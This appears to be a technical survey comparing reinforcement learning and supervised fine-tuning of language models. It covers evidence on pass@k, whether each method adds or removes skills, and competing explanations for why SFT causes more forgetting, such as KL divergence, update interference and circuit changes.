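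Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt at each. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models came to solve as many problems and then more. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version at $k = 128$. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

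RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 drops from over 99% to 50%.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. The base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

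*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This was an easy test for the amplification view, because a single attempt by the base model succeeded 23.5% of the time. The paper also found that short RL runs mostly improved formatting, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

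Amplification can be dramatic enough to look like a new skill. Li and Liu give the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, in which each response's original probability $p_0$ is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 22,000. A model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would then succeed 96% of the time, while one that succeeded once in a billion would succeed about once in 45,000 attempts.

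In practice, RL also has to sample a success before it can reinforce one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents whose prior beliefs conflict with new evidence. A run learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts had each included at least one where the action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and that number held across learning rates, model sizes and variants of GRPO.

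### Problems the starting model could not solve

The best-known counter-evidence is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper in which Liu, Diao and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They report that the trained model always succeeded on many tasks that the starting model never solved, however often they sampled it.

However, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that *ProRL*'s starting model had already been through SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. So although *ProRL* contradicts the claim that RL can't take a model beyond its starting point, it doesn't show what RL can do without demonstrations. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes recent work in which RL extended a model's abilities only when SFT had first taught it basic skills.

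Matsutani and colleagues found that the *ProRL* model produced fewer distinct correct solutions on competition mathematics than the model it started from. So one long RL run can add abilities on unfamiliar tasks while narrowing the range of the model's solutions on familiar ones.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in models they trained themselves. On mathematics, RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of competitive programming problems.

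*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that pass@256 falls because the model is trained too long on problems it can already solve. In its first test, some problems that the base model had failed to solve became solvable during RL. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem that a model solves on one attempt in 256 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and the untrained model would probably solve it in another 256.

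The second test in that reply doesn't have this problem. The researchers grouped training problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained on one group at a time. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on easier groups could lower it, with larger declines for the easiest ones. This suggests that the narrowing depends on which problems developers use and isn't built into RL.

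It is harder to tell whether RL produces new ways of solving problems. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label the strategy behind each answer, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's answers used binary search. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model would never use binary search, which is surely in its pretraining data.

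On this evidence, "amplifies" fairly describes typical RL runs on mathematics, where the base model already succeeds sometimes, but RL is not limited to amplifying existing capabilities.

### Does SFT install new skills?

When Yue and colleagues repeated their test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. The base model didn't catch up when given more attempts, although it had caught up with the RL model that way. This is good evidence that demonstrations from a strong teacher can enable a student to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It is weaker evidence about how SFT compares with RL, because the two models were trained by different developers on different data.

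Matsutani and colleagues tried to count distinct solutions instead of solved problems. They sampled 256 answers per problem from base, RL and SFT models, grouped answers with similar wording, and counted the groups. RL reduced the number of distinct answers, both correct and wrong. SFT increased the number of distinct correct answers and left the wrong ones largely in place. These results would count against the claim that SFT replaces capabilities if "replace" meant that new solutions push out old ones within mathematics.

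The RL result is more convincing than the SFT result. An RL model gets more of its 256 attempts right, so if it gives fewer distinct correct answers, its correct answers must resemble one another more. An SFT model also gets more attempts right, so it has more correct answers to sort into groups, which could by itself raise the number of distinct ones. The sorting compares strings of characters, so two long answers could count as different solutions just because their wording differs. Matsutani and colleagues did not control for training data, although they found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a small model themselves with one demonstration per problem.

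Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models. They tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model in three steps:

1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activations that makes it take such a step.
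3. The base model then wrote new answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

The reasoning model determines when the hybrid uses the base model's skills. If the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the training mostly taught the model when to use skills it already had.

For four RL-trained models, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. For SFT models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had SFT followed by RL, since their published scores for the four models with SFT alone average about 8%. The fairest comparison uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for both methods:

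| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61% | 82% | 96% |
| SFT | 61% | 66% | 98% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use its existing skills, while SFT on a teacher's reasoning adds new ones. Their controls support the claim about RL. With random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model, and when the kind of step was chosen at random, it recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap. Still, for the two larger RL models, the hybrid recovered only about half the gap on the harder benchmarks, so RL may have taught them more than when to use existing skills.

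The conclusion about SFT rests on a failed attempt to rebuild the model, which is weaker evidence than a successful one. SFT may have installed new skills, or the method may have missed the right directions, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Recovery was near zero for the two smallest SFT models and higher for the two largest, which would make sense if larger base models already have more of the teacher's skills. None of this shows that SFT removed any skills, because Venhoff and colleagues did not test whether the old ones still worked.

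### How each method can lose a strategy

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of loss that covers both methods. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then carries it out. Each strategy gains support on a new problem $x'$ from every training problem $x_i$ on which it works, in proportion to the overlap $c(x', x_i)$ between the two problems' features. RL, run to its limit with a vanishing KL penalty, keeps only the strategies with the most support:

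$$S_{\text{RL}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ works on } x_i].$$

The surviving strategies keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. SFT follows the same rule, except that a strategy gains support only when a demonstration used it:

$$S_{\text{SFT}}(x') = \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ is the strategy demonstrated for } x_i].$$

Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C on some new problem 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. A and B both work on every training problem and C works on none. The teacher happened to use B in every demonstration. The theory then gives these frequencies:

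| Strategy | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 83% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 0% |

If the new problem needs A, RL helps and SFT does severe harm. If it needs B, SFT helps far more than RL. If it needs C, both methods destroy the ability to solve it. Both can therefore make a model lose strategies, but SFT can lose more of them because it also drops strategies that work on the training problems if the teacher didn't use them.

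The theory also explains why pass@k can rise or fall after RL. At $N$ attempts, the result depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in $N$ tries. If the base model succeeds on more than 0.36% of attempts for nearly all problems, and RL removes every working strategy for 10% of the problems, the base model's pass@1024 is at least 5 points higher than the RL model's. If the base model succeeds on less than 0.024% of attempts for 10% of the problems, and RL raises the success rate above 0.36% for nearly all problems, the RL model's pass@1024 is at least 2.5 points higher. RL creates no strategy in either case, so even a clear rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has learned a new way to reason.

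These theorems assume that the training problems share no features, that the model's internal features stay fixed, and that training runs to its limit. They also fix the list of strategies, so neither method can create a new one. The theory can therefore explain how SFT makes a teacher's strategy common and a student's strategy disappear, but it does not address whether SFT can teach a strategy the student never had.

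In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effect of SFT seemed to depend heavily on the student's relation to the teacher. They fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations by Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B got worse in every domain outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B, which comes from the same family as the teacher, got worse in many areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond. The RL versions of the two models changed in opposite directions on many tasks despite identical training data. The match with the teacher is a plausible explanation for the difference under SFT, but one student from each family is too few to establish it. Cheng and colleagues also used the same two learning rates as Rajani and colleagues, which differ fiftyfold, so their comparison of SFT with RL has the same confound.

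### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

In a related study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues found that RL with a reward for correct results coped better than SFT with changes in the rules of a task and in the images the model saw, while SFT tended to memorise its training data. In one test, a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed SFT first, to make the model's output format stable.

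This experiment measures how far a newly taught skill transfers. It doesn't show whether SFT removed a skill the model already had, so it doesn't directly support either meaning of "replace". The training data also did little to teach the model to read the rule, because the rule never changed. A model can imitate every demonstration perfectly by always treating a king as 10, and more SFT on the same data wouldn't correct that.

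Length of training also matters. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the card game and tested the models at intervals during SFT. Accuracy under the changed rule rose at first and fell only later, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL then recovered much of the loss:

| Accuracy under the changed rule | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
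|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

RL brought neither model above its best SFT checkpoint, so Jin and colleagues argue that RL restores what excessive SFT has damaged. They also report that RL could not fully repair the model after too much SFT.

The Llama result substantially challenges the idea that SFT can only memorise, but the Qwen result is weak. These percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands, in which case Qwen's entire loss and recovery amounts to six hands. Jin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its score on this same test, so some decline afterwards was likely by chance alone. Their paper is an early draft about a single game and leaves open whether a developer who stopped SFT at the right moment would still gain anything from RL on other tasks.

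### Which meaning of "replace" the evidence supports

None of these studies checks one SFT run for both new skills and lost ones at a learning rate matched to RL's. They support different parts of the claim:

| Study | Does SFT install new skills? | Does SFT remove old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Rajani and colleagues | Mathematics scores rose, but they didn't test whether the skill was new | Scores fell, and some fell under GRPO too |
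| Yue and colleagues | Yes, with a strong teacher | Not tested |
| Matsutani and colleagues | Probably, judging by more varied correct answers | Not within mathematics |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Probably, because existing skills explain little of the gain | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Their theory rules it out by assumption | Yes, and RL can too |
| Jin and colleagues | Early SFT improved transfer to a new rule | Longer SFT reduced that transfer |

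There is fairly strong evidence that SFT adds new skills when the teacher is much better than the student. There is also strong evidence that models lose old skills during SFT, but the contrast with RL is less sharp than the slogan suggests. "Replace" also implies that the new skill pushed the old one out, and there is almost no evidence for that. Rajani and colleagues came closest to looking for such a cause, in their freezing test, and didn't find one.

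Li and Liu argue for distinguishing elicitation, which makes behaviour within a model's practical reach more likely, from creation, which extends that reach, instead of contrasting SFT with RL. What counts as within reach depends on the budget. For example, a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is likely out of reach with 256 samples but within reach with 100,000.

By this distinction, SFT on a model's own correct answers is mostly elicitation, because no teacher supplies new skills. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this kind of SFT with GRPO, which also learns from the model's own attempts, on the same prompts. GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate on the main test. For one prompt set, running SFT for several rounds with fresh answers narrowed the gap from 10.9 points to 7.7. On problems unlike the training data, GRPO's lead for that prompt set was about 3 points, too small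 to rule out chance.

RL can also add skills from outside the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve in many attempts. A teacher gives a little guidance on a few of them, so that some attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did.

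## Why would off-policy training forget more?

In most direct comparisons, models lose more of their earlier skills with SFT than with RL. A popular explanation is that the SFT data comes from a source other than the model being trained. Since a correct answer is correct whoever wrote it, this explanation needs a mechanism that links the source of the text to the forgetting.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%, and both A and B are right. RL with a reward of 1 for a right answer changes the logits, on average, by +0.03 for A, +0.0175 for B and −0.0475 for C. SFT on a demonstration that contains B changes them by −0.60, +0.65 and −0.05. Nearly all of the SFT update shifts the model from one right answer to another, which doesn't improve accuracy.

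The RL update is small because a model's own samples exert no average pull by themselves. If the model trained on everything it wrote, right or wrong, the expected change would be

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only differences in reward move the model, so the expected update shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.) SFT keeps pushing until the model reproduces the demonstrator's wording.

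### The nearest solution

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, turn this idea into a general principle: of all the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training tends to find one close to the base model. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over answers and $S$ the set of right ones. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

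The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the nearest perfect policy is $p(\cdot \mid S)$, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. In the example, this policy answers A 63% of the time and B 37%, and its divergence from the base model is −ln 0.95, or 0.05. A model that always answers B has a divergence of 1.05, about 20 times as much.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the nearest perfect policy. In their analysis, each step keeps only the model's correct samples and then fits the model to them. The proof assumes that this fit is almost exact and that the set of possible policies has a convenient mathematical form, which is generally not true of neural networks. Ordinary gradient steps can also miss the nearest policy. In the example, A's logit rises faster than B's, so the more common right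 answer becomes even more common relative to the rarer one. The same narrowing appears in pass@k tests after RL. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect RL to find a nearby solution, but not the nearest one.

To test the principle, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty on the language tasks, and the SFT answers came from stronger models such as DeepSeek R1. They measured forgetting by accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval, and for the robot, by success at opening and closing drawers.

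Rajani and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO at learning rates that differed fiftyfold. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models over overlapping ranges of learning rates and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the earlier benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in the mathematics runs.

They also found that the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model, with the base model first and measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted the losses fairly well. In the language-model runs, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the divergence causes forgetting, because a higher learning rate or a longer run could increase both.

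### A task with a known nearest solution

For a better test, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes in FashionMNIST, using 500 images of each. Then they fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

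In the initial training, the parity labels were random choices among the right digits, so a network that learned them well would give each right digit a probability of about 0.2. The fine-tuning methods differed in how far they pulled it from there:

- One SFT set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. For a network that starts with an even spread, this solution has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6, with the trained network first.
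- Another SFT set used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones, for a divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.9.
- RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.
- An "oracle" SFT set drew its labels from the nearest perfect policy, which the researchers could calculate for each image.

SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than on-policy RL. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the target and forgetting changed as predicted. It also counts against the simplest version of the off-policy claim, since the oracle labels came from a fixed distribution rather than from the network's current outputs. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. On this evidence, forgetting depends on how far the data move the model from its starting point, and training on the model's own samples is one way to keep that distance short.

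Across roughly 500 runs per method, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two arbitrary SFT sets had different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but they fell on the same curve once plotted against divergence. Other measures did worse:

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 96% |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 93% |
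| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

The theorem concerns the divergence with the trained model first, while the empirical law uses the opposite order. The order hardly matters in ParityMNIST, where both versions predict forgetting well, but the two values can differ greatly when a model nearly stops giving some of its old answers.

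None of this explains why changing how a network answers parity questions should affect how well it recognizes clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training steps with a larger shift in divergence also tended to move the weights in a direction that increased the loss on clothes. We would expect this if the two tasks share weights, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand the mechanism.

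### Own samples or negative examples

RL also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which SFT never does. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives right attempts a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own right answers, sampled afresh throughout training. SimPO trains the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones generated by another model. 1–0 Reinforce retained earlier skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the off-policy methods with a smaller divergence.

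The comparison between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is good evidence that low forgetting doesn't require negative examples. The SimPO result is harder to interpret, because SimPO differs from SFT in its loss function as well as in its use of negative examples. All four results come from one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

### Forward and reverse KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data, but they start from the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse. Its ideal policy is the reweighted base model that Li and Liu describe, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta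 \log Z$. Substituting this into the RL objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so maximising the left side is the same as minimising the reverse divergence.

The forward divergence is large when the model gives little probability to something the target does often, so minimising it makes the model cover everything in the target. The reverse divergence is large when the model often does something the target rarely does, so minimising it allows the model to settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show why RL might not forget more, although this difference suggests it should, since RL can abandon old behaviour altogether.

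In the simulation, the model outputs a single number. The target distribution has 75% of its probability in an "old" bump around −3 and 25% in a "new" bump around 3.5. The model starts near the old bump and trains until its overlap with the new bump has risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old bump to reach the new one. It loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old bump under the forward divergence, which SFT minimizes, and 0.70 under the reverse, so SFT forgets less. If the model has two bell curves, one near the old bump and the other starting at 0.5, SFT forgets more. Minimizing the reverse divergence moves the second curve to the new bump and leaves the first almost unchanged, while minimizing the forward divergence loses 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the two-curve model, since they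 already have many distinct kinds of behaviour.

The two-curve result has a confound that the text-based experiments share in other forms. The forward run that learned the new bump used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse run. At the reverse run's rate, forward training didn't reach the new bump within the 1,000-step limit. The number of curves also mattered more than the direction of the divergence, because going from one curve to two cut SFT's loss from 0.64 to 0.12. When the second curve started at a distance of 4 to 6 from the new bump instead of 3, RL began to forget as well.

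A bigger problem is that the simulation has no prompts. Its old and new behaviour share a single probability distribution, so one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so raising the probability of an answer to a chemistry question doesn't by itself lower the probability of its answers about history. Any damage to those answers must come through the shared weights, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation is a useful correction to the idea that reverse KL must forget more, but it doesn't explain forgetting in language models.

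### Results for Llama and Qwen

In more informative experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. For SFT, they used correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the larger models' changes in percentage points, first on the trained task and then averaged over the other tests.

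| Model and training task | SFT | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +8.6 / +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +6.4 / +0.6 |
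| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 | +11.9 / +0.1 |

The contrast is large and consistent, and it extends to conversation. Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after RL.

REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that uses the raw reward without comparing attempts. With rewards of 1 and 0, it learns only from successes, like Shenfeld and colleagues' 1–0 Reinforce. It usually improved the trained task less than GRPO did, and a smaller improvement could by itself reduce forgetting. But when the Llama model was trained on MMLU, REINFORCE achieved most of SFT's gain with no average loss on other tasks, while SFT lost an average of 38.5 points on them.

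They also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made little difference to the balance of gains and losses except for Llama models trained on IFEval. So the penalty isn't the main source of RL's advantage. The result also limits what the derivation above can explain, because the equivalence between RL and the reverse divergence depends on that penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tested Shenfeld and colleagues' forgetting law and found weaker support for it. Across their two smallest models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO diverged the least and forgot the least, as the law predicts, but divergence didn't reliably predict which SFT runs forgot more. They also pooled tasks on which divergence has very different scales, which would weaken the correlation. Llama 3.2 1B diverged by 1,255 and lost 24 points after SFT on Countdown, but diverged by only 61 and lost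 26 points after SFT on IFEval.

Neither theory easily explains the runs in which the model trained on its own correct answers, written before training began. Those answers are samples from $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the nearest perfect policy, so SFT on them should do little damage. Yet with MMLU as the training task, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers. Training on its own answers also left it with a divergence of 39 from the base model, compared with 4 for GRPO.

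The fine-tuned model had therefore moved far from the distribution that produced its data. It was trained for two passes on at most five answers per prompt, so it may have memorised particular wordings. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but it also reduced the gain on the trained task. So some of the forgetting probably comes from how SFT runs are set up rather than whose text they use, and later work with retuned SFT examines that possibility.

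### Collisions between weight updates

Another possible explanation is that SFT changes the weights more than RL does. If two tasks use the same weights, an update for one can undo what the model learned for the other, and a larger update can undo more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer. They suggest that SFT after RL overwrites what the model learned from RL, and that the reverse might happen if RL made the larger changes.

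Their pruning test complicates this idea. They trained a model with each method at the same learning rate, then reversed a random half of the weight changes. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for RL but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for SFT. Much of what SFT changed evidently made little difference to these tests, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. This fits the ParityMNIST results, where weight change predicted forgetting much less well than output divergence did.

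The direction of the updates may matter more. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, code and logic, and compared the weight changes from each task. The SFT changes had a typical size of 7.4, compared with about 0.03 for RL, and those from different tasks overlapped. The cosine similarity between two tasks' updates, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 or −1 for parallel ones, had a magnitude between about 0.1 and 1 for SFT, but around 0.00001 for RL.

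Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to GRPO's weights. Let $s_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $k$, $\bar{s}$ the average of these gradients over the $G$ attempts at a prompt, and $w_k$ the weight on each attempt. The weights in a group sum to zero, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k w_k s_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k w_k (s_k - \bar{s}).$$

In GRPO, anything that all the attempts at a prompt have in common cancels out. For example, if every attempt at a mathematics problem uses the same formal style, GRPO doesn't reinforce that style, whereas SFT on formal solutions reinforces it every time. Zhu and colleagues bound the interference between two tasks, measured by the inner product of their gradients. For SFT, the bound is the product of the two gradients' typical sizes. For GRPO, it is the product of the typical differences among attempts at the same prompt, which were far smaller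 in their measurements.

These are upper limits, and a smaller upper limit on interference per step doesn't show that a whole training run interferes less. The cancellation comes from how GRPO compares rewards, so an off-policy method with weights that sum to zero would have it too. REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce forgot little without it, so the cancellation can't be necessary for RL's advantage, although with on-policy data the pull of a model's own samples averages out anyway.

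A merging experiment tests interference more directly, because the tasks aren't trained in sequence. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model for each task and then added all the weight changes together. The separate RL models scored 9.3 points above the base model on average, and the merged one scored 6.6 points above it. The separate SFT models averaged 5.5 points above the base model, but the merged one scored 9.2 points below it. Averaging the SFT changes instead of adding them was nearly as bad.

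When one model was trained on the tasks in sequence, RL improved all four skills and SFT lowered all four. Forgetting can't fully explain the SFT result. Logic came last, so no later task could have overwritten it, yet accuracy on it fell from 31% to 9%. SFT on logic alone raised accuracy to 35%, so the earlier SFT stages may have left the model less able to learn. SFT and RL also used different datasets for mathematics and code, and SFT's learning rate was about three times as high, although the difference in learning rate is too small to explain by itself why SFT's updates were 250 times as large.

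Training on one task can improve another even when the two tasks change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. RL on mathematics raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, although the cosine similarity between the RL updates for the two tasks was close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in a model with 1.5 billion weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003.

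Zhu and colleagues also call RL's updates sparse because only about 20% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for SFT. But smaller updates will fall below any fixed threshold more often. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own RL runs came from bfloat16, a number format so coarse that adding less than about 0.004 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

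### Changes to circuits and representations

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training it on science questions. They replaced the activity of attention heads with activity from an altered question and checked which replacements changed the answer. The base model's circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the total. After two passes through the data, SFT had kept 59.0% of these heads and RL had kept 72.5%. The two methods kept similar shares when the model had learned little of the new task, and the gap grew as it learned more.

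The researchers also report that the RL model kept more of its earlier skills than the SFT model did, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger. This does not directly contradict the forgetting law, because they measured divergence on benchmarks for earlier skills, while the law uses prompts from the new task. But the result still counts against the broader idea that keeping outputs similar to the base model's protects old skills, because outputs on the old benchmarks should be at least as relevant as outputs on the new task.

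The design limits what we can conclude about the cause. The RL model started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT and SFT followed by RL. The circuit was also the one the model used for chemistry questions, the kind of task it was learning. A change there shows that SFT altered how the model answers such questions, but not that it damaged the components behind the skills it lost.

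Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this last problem by comparing how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, which had nothing to do with the new task. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs' representations have the same similarities to one another as in the base model, an RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. So SFT seems to change the model's processing well outside the training task. This doesn't establish that those changes cause the lost accuracy, and in ParityMNIST, changes in activations predicted forgetting only moderately well.

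### Rewards as the source of protection

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute more of the difference to how RL uses rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, the SFT model's accuracy was on average 10.4 points below each task's best score, compared with 2.3 points for the GRPO model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO left it at 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once lowered it to 33.2%, so training on them in sequence wasn't the main cause of the drop.

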